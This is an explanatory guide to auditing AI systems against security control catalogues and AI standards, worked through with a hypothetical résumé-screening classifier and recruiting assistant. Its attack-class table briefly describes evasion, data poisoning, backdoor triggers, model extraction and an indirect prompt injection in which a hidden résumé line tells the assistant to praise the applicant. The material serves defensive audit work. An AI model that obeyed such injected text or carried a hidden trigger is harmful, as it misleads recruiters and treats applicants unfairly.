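# Auditing AI systems with security control catalogues: adversarial robustness, privacy and continuous monitoring

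## What control catalogues are and why learned models strain them

A control catalogue is a published, numbered list of controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that an information system or its owner must have. An organisation selects the controls that suit its system, and auditors check the system against that selection. The standard American example is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards for the federal government. Federal agencies must apply a minimum set of these controls, and companies may choose to adopt them.

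NIST wrote the catalogue for all kinds of information systems. In August 2025 it proposed overlays, sets of additions and changes that would adapt it to AI systems. AI systems need separate treatment because many learn their behaviour from examples, and such a system can satisfy controls meant for ordinary software and still be easy to manipulate.

### How SP 800-53 is built

The catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, CM for configuration management and SI for system and information integrity. NIST numbers the controls within a family in the order it added them, not by importance. A base control states a safeguard. Control enhancements, which have an additional number in brackets, extend or strengthen it, and an organisation that selects an enhancement must also implement the base control. Each entry also has a discussion, a list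 of related controls and references.

Many controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. The organisation can write any value in some blanks and must choose from a fixed list in others. Control AU-4, for instance, requires enough storage for audit records to meet a retention requirement that the organisation specifies. Once filled in, the value becomes part of the control, and assessors judge the system against the completed text. The blanks let one catalogue serve very different systems, but they also let the organisation under audit set part of the standard it is judged against.

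SI-10, Information Input Validation, is a good example of a control. It has a base control and six enhancements. The base control reads "Check the validity of the following information inputs", followed by a blank for the list of inputs. It does not specify who must do the checking, because NIST removed the responsible party from control statements in the 2020 revision so that they would describe outcomes. According to the control's discussion section, an input is valid if it matches a definition of format and content (character set, length, numerical range, acceptable values). If a field accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, then "387", "abc" and "%K%" are invalid and the system should refuse them. These checks are partly for accuracy and partly for defence, since an attacker who can enter special characters in a field may get a program to treat data as a command.

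| Enhancement | What it requires | Blanks to fill |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10(1) Manual override capability | A way for authorised people to override validation, with an audit of its use | Inputs; authorised individuals |
| SI-10(2) Review and resolve errors | Review and resolution of validation errors within a set time | Time period |
| SI-10(3) Predictable behavior | Verification that the system responds to invalid inputs in a predictable, documented way | None |
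| SI-10(4) Timing interactions | Attention to timing between components when choosing a response to invalid inputs | None |
| SI-10(5) Restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats | Acceptance of inputs only from named sources, in named formats, or both | Sources; formats |
| SI-10(6) Injection prevention | Prevention of untrusted data injections, for example by an interface that keeps data apart from code | None |

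A hypothetical company receives 200,000 job applications a year. It scores every résumé with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories or scores them, trained on 50,000 past applications. The company invites the top 20%, or 40,000 people, to interview. Because the cut-off is a share of applicants, anyone who gets a weak résumé into the top 20% displaces another applicant. The company also has an assistant built on a language model, which reads résumés and answers recruiters' questions about them.

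The company fills the SI-10 blank with "uploaded résumé files and application form fields". Its engineers check file type, file size, character set and whether the dates make sense. An assessor can verify all this in an afternoon by uploading a few bad files, and the company will pass. The completed control does not cover whether the wording of a well-formed résumé can mislead the classifier.

### Baselines

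No organisation needs every control in the catalogue. NIST's companion publication *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) provides baselines, which are sets of controls that apply by default. The organisation separately rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's impact level, a rule NIST calls the "high water mark". Each impact level has its own security baseline, and a separate privacy baseline covers the processing of personal information.

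The organisation then tailors the baseline. It can add or remove controls, fill in details that the controls leave open, or substitute a comparable safeguard where the original is impractical. NIST requires the organisation to account for every control in the baseline and record its reasons for each one it drops.

SI-10 appears in the moderate and high baselines but not in the low one, and none of its six enhancements appears in any baseline. A company that adopts only the moderate baseline has therefore not selected SI-10(6), the enhancement on injection. It may even be able to drop SI-10 itself. NIST counts SI-10 among the controls that support integrity alone, so a system rated moderate only because of confidentiality may be able to omit it, provided a risk assessment supports the decision and protection is not weakened. The hiring company could easily decide to do this, because a leak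 of applicants' personal data is clearly a security problem, while a wrong score can look like a quality issue for the personnel department.

NIST has not adapted the baselines to AI. When it updated the catalogue in August 2025, it added a few items after a consultation on secure and reliable software patches but left the baselines unchanged. In a draft outline of its overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. One of the draft's two use cases is automated résumé screening.

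### What an audit is, and what it is not

NIST's online glossary defines an *audit*, in wording taken from an international standard, as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the subject fulfils the audit criteria. The same entry also gives a definition from US security practice, in which an auditor reviews records and activities to assess whether controls are adequate and to ensure compliance with policy. The glossary's *security audit* entry adds detecting breaches and recommending changes.

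The difference in wording affects what the auditor has to assess. If the criterion is SI-10 as the hiring company completed it, an auditor using the international definition finds that the file checks work and records the criterion as met. Under the US definition, the auditor also has to assess whether file checks adequately protect a model that scores free text. An engagement letter that doesn't specify which definition applies can cause problems later.

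In an internal audit, an organisation uses its own staff or hires an outsider to audit it. External auditors come from a second party, such as a customer, or from a third party with no stake in the result. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines an external audit organisation as one that issues reports to third parties outside the entity it audits.

Three other activities often pass under the same name:

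- A test runs the system, or a part of it, and compares the result with what should have happened. Developers, specialist testers and assessors all run tests. An audit draws on test results but also on records, interviews and configuration, and it has criteria that somebody fixed beforehand.
- A risk assessment estimates how likely various harms are and how bad they would be. The organisation usually does this itself. Microsoft, in its guidance on AI security risk assessment, offers a starting table that rates evasion of a model as high in likelihood and medium in impact, and poisoning of its training data as low in likelihood and high in impact. It suggests that security architects, machine learning engineers and red-team members (people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses) draw up a similar table for their own systems. Such ratings set priorities, and nobody passes or fails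 them. For a company that trains on applications from the public, "low" for poisoning deserves a second look.
- A certification is a formal statement by a certification body that a product, system or management process meets a named standard. It normally rests on an audit. Its readers see the certificate and seldom the evidence.

### The Risk Management Framework

Audits of this kind take place inside a larger cycle. The NIST Risk Management Framework has seven steps, which federal agencies must follow and other organisations may. For the hiring company they would run roughly like this:

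1. Prepare. The company decides who answers for the system and how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Categorize. It analyses the impact of a failure and arrives at an impact level.
3. Select. It chooses controls from SP 800-53 on the basis of its risk assessment.
4. Implement. Its engineers and managers put the controls into operation and document how.
5. Assess. Assessors determine whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired results.
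6. Authorize. A senior official looks at the remaining risk and decides whether the system may operate.
7. Monitor. The company keeps checking the controls and the risks for as long as the system runs.

In the sixth step, authorisation, an official with the power to do so accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company has applied its controls. This is a management decision, and a system with known weaknesses can still be authorised. An auditor may examine any of the seven steps, including whether the system was categorised sensibly in the second, since a mistake there carries through to every later step.

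### Where learned models strain the apparatus

All of this works best on a system whose intended behaviour somebody has written down. In payroll software, a programmer writes the overtime rule, and an assessor who doubts a payslip can look it up. The hiring classifier contains no written rule for what makes a good résumé. Training adjusted its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to fit 50,000 past applications. The surrounding code would be the same if the company had used a different 50,000, so an assessor could read every line of it and every configuration setting and learn very little about who gets an interview. Past applicants could also influence the model's behaviour without ever having an account on the system, because their documents became training data.

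The lack of a specification is probably the harder problem. NIST warns that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only to the extent that requirements are "complete, well-defined, and can be accurately assessed". A field for numbers from 1 to 100 meets that condition. A tester can cover nearly every kind of input that matters by trying 0, 1, 100, 101 and a letter. Nobody can divide résumés up in this way, and nobody has written down the correct score for each one. The model learns from the outcomes of past applications, which reflect what the company did, and that may not be what it should have done. The assistant is even harder to specify, because a recruiter's question can have many acceptable answers.

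The gap affects SI-10 and its enhancements. SI-10(3) concerns behaviour on invalid inputs, but a résumé carefully worded to fool the classifier is valid by any definition the company is likely to write. SI-10(5) would restrict inputs to trusted sources, which a company that invites applications from the public cannot do. SI-10(6) relies on interfaces that separate data from code. A language model has no equally firm separation, because it receives the recruiter's question and the applicant's résumé together as text.

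Small changes also have wider effects than an assessor would expect. The draft overlay warns that "Minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior" and asks organisations to extend their impact analyses to software libraries and data pipelines. Although one wrong character can break ordinary software, engineers can usually trace which functions depend on the changed line and test those again. If the hiring company retrains its classifier with a few hundred extra applications, any score may move, and engineers have no similar way to trace which ones. If the update moved 1% of a year's applicants across the cut-off in either direction, 2,000 people would get a different result, and average accuracy might barely change.

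Learned models also strain controls on repair. Control SI-2, Flaw Remediation, requires an organisation to identify and correct flaws, test updates before installing them, and install security-relevant updates within a period that it sets. These steps depend on an update being available. If an auditor shows that a certain style of phrasing raises a résumé by ten places, the company cannot expect a supplier to release a patch for it. The company can retrain the model, filter inputs, or add human review. Retraining again raises the problem of wide side effects, and a filter may miss the next phrasing.

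NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that published impossibility results limit what some common defences can achieve. Most defences are therefore adopted because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. NIST's contrast with cryptography is somewhat overstated, since most ciphers in daily use rest on problems that experts only believe to be hard. But a machine learning control that passes a test in March may still fail in June, even if nobody has changed the system.

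In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) of NIST write that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". As an example, they match the threat of model poisoning to eleven familiar controls, including least privilege, configuration change control, integrity checks and SI-10. They are surely right about a large part of the hiring system. Access controls and integrity checks work well against someone trying to overwrite the model file, but they do much less against an applicant who poisons the training data by applying for a job in the normal way, using only the permissions applicants are meant to have. The list of controls may stay much the same, but the evidence an auditor accepts that a control works has to change. For the learned parts of the system, that evidence has to include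 how the model behaves under attack.

### The attack classes

The same NIST taxonomy gives auditors a common vocabulary for those attacks. It separates predictive AI, such as the classifier, from generative AI, such as the assistant. Within each, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs (a violation of integrity), or extract private information. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that developers built in to prevent harmful uses. Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and the draft overlay uses these identifiers to link controls to attacks.

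| Attack class | What the attacker does | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output | An applicant rewords a weak résumé until it clears the cut-off |
| Data poisoning | Adds or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves | Someone plants applications that end up among the 50,000 |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model itself | A supplier delivers a model with tampered parameters |
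| Backdoor poisoning | Poisons the model so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears | Any résumé that names one fictitious certificate scores highly |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model consume excessive time or power | Odd documents stall screening just before a deadline |
| Membership inference | Decides from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data | An outsider learns that a certain person once applied |
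| Reconstruction, or data extraction | Recovers the content of training data | Details from an old application come to light |
| Property inference | Learns facts about the training data as a whole | A rival learns what share of past applicants came from its own staff |
| Model extraction | Learns a model's parameters or design by querying it | A coaching firm builds a copy of the classifier to practise on |
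| Prompt injection | Places instructions in text a language model reads so that it acts against its operator's wishes | A résumé contains a hidden line telling the assistant to praise the applicant |

NIST uses the term indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive in material the model reads, such as a résumé, rather than from the person typing. It also distinguishes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls training examples but not their labels. Job applicants are in that position because they write the application and the company decides the outcome.

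What the attacker knows can matter as much as the class of attack. An applicant who receives only an invitation or a rejection has little information to guide an attack. The coaching firm with its copy of the classifier can try thousands of wordings in private and submit the best. An auditor who tests evasion has to decide which of these attackers the test should represent.

NIST says the taxonomy is not exhaustive. The field moves quickly, and NIST counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning posted online between 2021 and July 2024. The taxonomy also leaves out conventional attacks on the platforms that host a model, which other security frameworks cover, and failures that involve no attacker. For example, it has no identifier for a failure in which the classifier ranks good candidates low because the company passed over people like them in the past.

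## Choosing the requirements to audit against

Before an audit starts, somebody has to choose its criteria. The hiring company can use SP 800-53 for its general safeguards, and four newer sets of requirements deal with AI directly:

- The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a control catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Companies often pair it with ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for managing information security.
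- ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems.
- Article 15 of the EU AI Act is a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes software for screening job applicants.

The four sets of requirements differ a good deal in how specific they are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, places AI standards on a spectrum from highly prescriptive to highly abstract, and describes ISO 42001 as a foundation that more detailed schemes put into practice. The more abstract a requirement is, the more the company under audit has to specify for itself, as it does when it fills in the blanks in SP 800-53. None of the four sets a figure for how well a model must perform under attack.

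### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance released the first version of its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 and version 1.1 in mid-2026. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243. Each control objective has a short specification, much like a base control in SP 800-53. The package also includes a questionnaire of 320 questions, implementation and auditing guidelines, and mappings to other frameworks.

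The matrix extends the Alliance's existing catalogue for cloud services, and most of it will look familiar to a security auditor. *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, Open Security Architecture's listing of an earlier version, has 21 controls for encryption and key management and 13 for Model Security (MDS), the domain the Alliance added for AI. An auditor could check well over 200 objectives and hardly examine the classifier.

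#### Who has to do what

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles and divides duties among them. A model provider trains and distributes models, an application provider builds products on them, and an AI customer uses those products. An orchestrated service provider runs platforms that connect models to a company's systems, and a cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure.

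Four of the Model Security controls relate most directly to robustness and monitoring. Their text and the duties below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* and *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

| Control | What it requires | Model provider | Shared with application provider | AI customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
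| MDS-06 Adversarial Attack Analysis | Processes and technical measures to assess the adversarial threats to each model | Study known attackers, list possible attacks, test the model and its data pipeline | Train testers, score and rank weaknesses, report at least yearly, review at least every six months | Not applicable |
| MDS-07 Robustness against Adversarial Attack / Model Hardening | Measures that harden the model against the relevant attacks already identified | Test regularly against known attacks and apply defences | None, since hardening needs access to the model's weights | Not applicable |
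| MDS-08 Model Integrity Checks | Regular comparison of checksums to detect unauthorised changes | Record a new checksum and version at every change, in a secure log | Compare checksums at least yearly, depending on risk, or when the model changes hands | Ask the application provider for evidence |
| MDS-10 Model Continuous Monitoring | Monitoring of performance metrics for sudden shifts or unexpected changes in predictions | Choose the metrics and correct the model when needed | Watch for drift and set up automated alerts | Not applicable |

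The last column could cause problems, because a company that calls itself an AI customer can use the guidelines to justify marking the controls on attack analysis, hardening and monitoring as not applicable. The Alliance reasonably exempts customers from hardening because they do not train the model and cannot access it. But the hiring company trained its own classifier, so it is a model provider for that part of the system, as well as the application provider and the customer. If it built the assistant on a supplier's language model, it is the application provider and the supplier is the model provider. If it bought the assistant as a finished product, it is only a customer and has to rely on evidence from others. An auditor should establish these roles before accepting that any control is not applicable.

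#### What the model controls leave open

The guidelines for MDS-06 recommend both white-box tests, in which the tester can see inside the model, and black-box tests, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. They point to NIST's taxonomy for a list of attacks, but they do not specify how strong the attacks should be, how many attempts a tester gets, or what result would be acceptable. A company could try ten reworded résumés, find that six got through, report this in its annual report, and still reasonably claim to have met the control.

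MDS-07 adds a requirement to mitigate the attacks but gives no way to measure whether the mitigation is sufficient. Its guidance also suits the assistant better than the classifier. The first recommendation is to write good system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model), but the classifier has no prompts. Training on adversarial examples could help the classifier, but it appears in a list of additional techniques that a provider "may include".

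The missing figures are noticeable because the same guidelines give figures elsewhere. For example, they suggest that an unattended computer should lock its screen after 15 minutes or less. Security specialists have long experience with screen locks and broadly agree on what is reasonable. There is no comparable agreement on how often an applicant should be able to fool a résumé classifier, and a single figure is unlikely to suit every model.

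MDS-08 is the easiest of the four to audit. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and with a cryptographic method, any change to the file will in practice produce a different value. An auditor can recompute the checksum and compare it with the recorded one. This detects whether someone has swapped the model file after approval. It doesn't detect poisoned training data, because the company would record the checksum of the poisoned model and every later check would match. A yearly comparison is also very infrequent for a system that decides on 200,000 applications a year.

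MDS-10 lets the provider choose the metrics and alert levels. It focuses on sudden or unexpected changes, so an auditor should ask how the provider would notice a slow one. If the classifier's accuracy fell by half a percentage point each month, each drop might be too small to trigger an alert.

The Data Security and Privacy domain includes controls such as data inventory, classification and disposal. The model controls also touch on privacy. MDS-04 requires documentation, and under its guidelines the provider should record whether it used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a procedure's output. MDS-07 lists differential privacy as an optional defence. Neither control gives a value for ε, the parameter that sets the limit, and if ε is large enough, the limit gives very little protection.

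#### Assessment and mappings

Control A&A-02 requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The Alliance also runs a public scheme called STAR for AI. At Level 1, a company completes the questionnaire itself and submits it to a registry. Level 2 requires a third-party audit and leads to certification. A customer who sees "STAR for AI" in a sales brochure should check which level it refers to.

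The Alliance also compared its 247 objectives with other frameworks. Bregkou reports that ISO/IEC 42001 covers 145 of them without a gap, 97 partly and 5 not at all. For the EU AI Act the figures are 50, 112 and 85. These figures measure how much of the matrix appears in the other document, so a company cannot use them to work out how much of the AI Act it would satisfy by implementing the matrix. The Alliance seems to have matched generously in places. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no detailed rules on encryption keys, yet only five objectives count as entirely missing from it. Presumably the Alliance counted broad management clauses as partial or full matches for specific controls.

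### ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, and the Alliance used that edition for its 2026 mapping. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation directs and checks its work. The organisation must assess its AI risks, consider the impact of its systems on individuals and society, audit itself internally and have senior management review the results. It compares its chosen controls with the 38 listed in an annex and justifies any it leaves out.

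Several of these controls apply to the model indirectly. Under one, the organisation defines how it will verify and validate its AI systems and specifies the criteria. Another covers operation, including monitoring performance, and others cover the quality and origin of data. In each case the organisation decides what is good enough. The hiring company could require the classifier to agree with experienced recruiters on 85% of résumés, test this, and conform without trying a résumé written to deceive it. A good auditor would ask why the risk assessment had missed evasion, but would have less to object to if the company had considered evasion, set an easy criterion and recorded its reasons.

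ISO/IEC 27001:2022 covers the conventional security controls that ISO/IEC 42001 mostly leaves out. Its annex lists 93 controls, including ones for access, logging, security testing and the protection of personal information. The two standards share a clause structure, so a company can meet both with one management system and have them audited together.

Companies usually obtain certification from a body that a national accreditation authority has approved. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out the requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. A certificate is normally valid for three years, with yearly surveillance audits. It covers the management system and is not evidence that the classifier resists manipulation.

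### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and information technology, published EN 304 223 as a European Standard in December 2025. It was developed from a voluntary code of practice that the British government issued at the start of that year. The standard has 13 principles, arranged by stage from design to end of life. Each principle contains provisions, and auditors need to distinguish the requirements, which use "shall", from the recommendations, which use "should".

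The standard requires developers to put models and systems through a security assessment before releasing them, and requires the organisation that operates a system to test it before deployment. It only recommends using independent testers. Operators must keep logs, but analysing them for drift or signs of poisoning is only recommended. The standard also requires protection for sensitive data such as training data, and recommends checking whether users could work out non-public details of a model from its outputs.

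The ETSI standard is short and focuses on AI, which makes it attractive to a company that finds 247 objectives too many. Like the others, it sets no numerical threshold for robustness, privacy or drift. ETSI describes its scope as systems that incorporate deep neural networks, so a company with a simpler statistical classifier should check whether the standard was meant for it. The standard does not restrict who may audit, so a company can assess itself or hire someone else to do it. Either way, it receives a report or a statement of conformity.

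### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness ..." and to perform consistently throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must have measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. This list largely matches the NIST taxonomy. Systems that keep learning after deployment must also be designed to limit the risk that their biased outputs feed back into future training.

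Much depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted in Article 15. The only figures the article requires are accuracy levels, which the provider chooses, measures and declares in the instructions for use. Its privacy coverage is limited to confidentiality attacks, and data protection law covers most other privacy requirements. Other articles of the Act cover monitoring after deployment. The EU has recently changed parts of the Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

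#### When it applies

These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act shortly before then through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening as one of these uses. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, is 2 August 2028.

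The delay is mostly about standards. The Act leaves technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, and the European Commission acknowledged that they had missed their August 2025 deadline. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that once the EU lists a finished standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities will then assume that the system meets the legal duties the standard covers unless there is reason to think otherwise. The standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, prEN 18282, is still a draft. An auditor can use it as guidance, but its text may change and it gives no legal protection. EN 304 223 gives no legal protection either, because ETSI did not write it in response to the Commission's request for AI Act standards.

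#### Who checks

For hiring systems, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without approval from an outside auditor. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Public authorities can investigate later. If the hiring company uses its classifier in the EU, it is also the provider under the Act, because it developed the system and put it into service for its own use. It therefore cannot pass responsibility for the assessment to a supplier.

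### The four sets side by side

| | AICM v1.1 | ISO/IEC 42001 with 27001 | ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary; released in mid-2026 | Voluntary; editions of 2023 and 2022 | Voluntary; European Standard since December 2025 | Law; applies to hiring systems from 2 December 2027; cybersecurity standard in draft |
| Robustness | Attack analysis, testing and hardening | Organisation sets its own test criteria | Security testing before release and deployment | "Appropriate" level; measures against named attacks |
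| Privacy | Separate domain; model documentation records privacy techniques | Impact assessment and protection of personal information | Protection of sensitive data; leakage checks recommended | Attacks on confidentiality |
| Monitoring | Performance metrics, drift and alerts | Monitoring in operation, internal audit, management review | Logging required; analysis for drift recommended | Consistent performance; further duties in other articles |
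| Numerical threshold | Some review intervals; none for robustness or drift in the model controls | None | None | None; provider declares its own accuracy levels |
| Who may audit | The company (Level 1) or a third party (Level 2) | Accredited certification body | The company or anyone it appoints | The provider itself, for hiring systems |
| What the audited party receives | Registry entry or certification | Certificate | Report or statement of conformity | Its own declaration of conformity and CE marking |

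The row on thresholds affects an auditor's work most. Whichever set the company chooses, somebody will have to write the acceptance criteria, the results that tests must reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes the related argument that standards have multiplied, but organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to check compliance. It mentions training data poisoning as a risk that does not fit existing audit procedures.

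### A study that counted 136 security concerns

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure how much vague requirements matter. It examines three other documents that organisations use as guidance. The first is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide from 2023 that is separate from the seven-step framework for information systems. The second is a toolkit on AI and data protection from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The third is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist from the EU.

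Five researchers read the documents line by line, looking for "security concerns", defined as any recommendation that could weaken security if followed exactly as written. They discussed disagreements and dropped any concern they could not agree on. They then assigned each remaining concern one of four root causes: a data vulnerability, an under-defined process, an ambiguous specification or an unenforceable control. They also rated its probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Multiplying the two ratings gives a risk score of up to 20. The study's metrics are based on these scores and on counts of concerns.

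| Metric | How the study calculates it | NIST AI RMF | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total concerns | Count | 78 | 28 | 30 |
| Risk Severity Index | Average risk score | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Each root cause's share of the total risk score, averaged over root causes | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | For each root cause, its share of concerns times its share of the risk score, added up | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
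| Compliance-Security Gap | Percentage of concerns rated high or extremely high | 69.23 | 75.00 | 80.00 |

The paper concludes that ALTAI is the most exposed to attack and that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap between compliance and security. I don't think the metrics can support either conclusion.

The Root Cause Vulnerability Score depends only on how many root causes a document has. It averages the root causes' shares of a total, which always add up to 1, so the score is one quarter with four root causes and one third with three. The study's expert reviewers rejected ALTAI's only "unenforceable control" concern, which left it with three root causes and raised its score from one quarter to one third, even though it had fewer concerns.

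The Attack Vector Potential Index has a similar flaw. It measures how far the concerns cluster under one root cause, so a document with a single trivial concern would score the maximum of 1. Squaring each root cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares gives exactly the published values of 0.29, 0.51 and 0.30. ALTAI scores high because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined processes.

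The Compliance-Security Gap has a more meaningful formula, but the paper misdescribes it. According to the abstract, 80% of the ICO toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved. The formula actually shows that 80% of all the toolkit's concerns were rated high-risk, and the study counts every one of those as unaddressed. The figures are also inconsistent. The percentages imply 54, 21 and 24 high-risk concerns, while the paper's breakdown by risk level gives 49, 17 and 19, possibly because the formula treats a likely event of moderate severity as high risk and the paper's risk matrix treats it as medium. The discussion section then gives the NIST gap as 56.41%, and one table swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows.

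The five researchers who did the scoring came from outside the author team. But every metric comes from that small panel's judgement and the paper's formulas, and none was checked against attacks on real systems or incident data. The researchers agreed closely on whether a passage raised a concern, with reliability values between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Those values do not cover the probability and severity ratings, which the panel settled by discussion. Four industry experts reviewed only a subset of the concerns, chosen mainly from the most serious, and took about 65 minutes on average.

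The count of 136 is most useful as a list of passages that careful readers found too vague. Examples include advice to ensure resilience that gives no benchmark and advice to audit periodically that gives no interval. The paper also acknowledges that none of the three documents was designed as a security standard, so the count should not be used to judge the people who wrote them. An auditor can use the paper's method without its metrics by reading each proposed requirement and asking whether two competent auditors would reach the same result. MDS-08 would probably pass that test, and MDS-07 would not.

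### A choice for the hiring company

The AICM is the best main set of criteria for this company. It is the only one of the four that combines separate controls for attack analysis, hardening, integrity and monitoring with detailed guidance for each role. The company does not need all 247 objectives. It could use the 13 Model Security controls, add those on input validation, prompts and training data, and rely on SP 800-53 for most conventional security.

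Open Security Architecture estimates that SP 800-53's coverage of the earlier version of the matrix averages 74.4%, but several of the explanations it gives do not match the controls they accompany. For example, it discusses monitoring a model at runtime under "Source Code Management". The company should therefore compare the control texts itself before it drops anything.

Before the auditor arrives, the company should also record its role for each component, listing the classifier under "model provider" so that nobody can remove the attack controls later. It should write its own acceptance criteria into MDS-06, MDS-07 and MDS-10, as it would fill in a blank in SP 800-53. For evasion, the criteria should state what share of rejected résumés a tester may lift over the cut-off by rewording, and how many attempts the tester gets for each. The auditor should review these figures before testing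 begins, because a company that has already seen its results will be tempted to choose figures it can meet.

If the company hires in the EU, Article 15 is compulsory from December 2027, whatever else it chooses. For now, the article's list of attacks is a good way to check that the audit hasn't missed anything obvious, and the company should revisit its criteria when the cybersecurity standard is final. ISO certification makes sense if business partners ask for it, or if nobody in the company is clearly responsible for the system. It would be a poor first step if the company's main worry is that applicants can game the classifier. A much smaller firm could reasonably use EN 304 223 instead of the matrix, provided it treats the recommendations on independent testing and log analysis as requirements. NIST's overlays may eventually be a better fit because they use the SP 800-53 controls directly,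 but the one for predictive AI is still only a draft outline.

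## Drawing the system boundary and matching threats to controls

Once the hiring company has chosen its criteria, it has to draw the system boundary, which defines the components an audit or authorisation covers. For ordinary software, a company can usually draw it around the application, its database and the servers they run on. For the hiring system, a boundary like that could leave out most of what determines who gets an interview. The classifier's training data may sit in an old personnel archive, its training code may run on an engineer's workstation, and the assistant may send every résumé to a language model on a supplier's servers.

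The company then has to match controls to the threats these components face. NIST, the US Department of Defense and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, have each published a way to do this. All three use controls from SP 800-53, but their selections differ noticeably.

### What belongs inside

One question settles most cases: could a change to this component alter who gets an interview, or reveal something about an applicant? If it could, the audit has to cover the component, either directly or through evidence from whoever runs it. Suppose the company built its assistant on a language model that a supplier hosts. The result would look roughly like this:

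| Component | Why it matters | Place in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and its 20% cut-off | They decide who gets an interview | Inside |
| The 50,000 past applications and their outcomes | The classifier learned from them | Inside, with the archive that holds them |
| Training code and data pipeline | They shape every future version of the classifier | Inside |
| Upload page, file checks and text extraction | They determine what text the models receive | Inside |
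| Cloud servers and network | They host everything above | Inside, with some controls left to the cloud provider |
| The assistant's instructions, permissions and logs | They limit what it can see and do | Inside |
| The supplier's language model | It writes the assistant's answers | Outside, but the audit covers the connection and the supplier's evidence |
| Recruiters' calendar software | It has no effect on scores | Outside |

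The training pipeline is probably the easiest component to overlook. It handles no live applications and may not be running on the day of the audit, so it can be mistaken for a development tool. If the company leaves it outside the system boundary, no assessor will ask who can add an application to the training set, and the company could pass its audit without anyone having considered the risk of data poisoning.

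Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFE-AI*, MITRE's framework for securing AI systems, that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume the information is now part of the model. The owner should then protect the model as it would protect the information, because somebody may be able to extract it. Under this rule, every copy of the hiring classifier, including retired versions and the one on a test server, needs the same protection as the job applications. Software teams often build in a loosely protected development environment and then move finished work into production. If a team trains on real job applications this way, it puts personal data in the less protected environment from the start.

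### The Defense Department's split between infrastructure and model

The Defense Department already had a formal process for approving information systems and had to decide how models fit into it. The second version of its AI cybersecurity tailoring guide (DoD, 2025) divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and the models that run on it. The infrastructure layer is the hosting environment (computing power, storage, networks and managed services). It needs an authorisation to operate, the sixth step of the Risk Management Framework.

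A model doesn't need its own authorisation. It goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only, and the team adds the results to the infrastructure's authorisation package. The evidence should include change records, acquisition documents and test results. The authorising official then makes one decision about the whole system. DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, so the model's assessment covers the training data. The infrastructure used to train a model also needs an authorisation.

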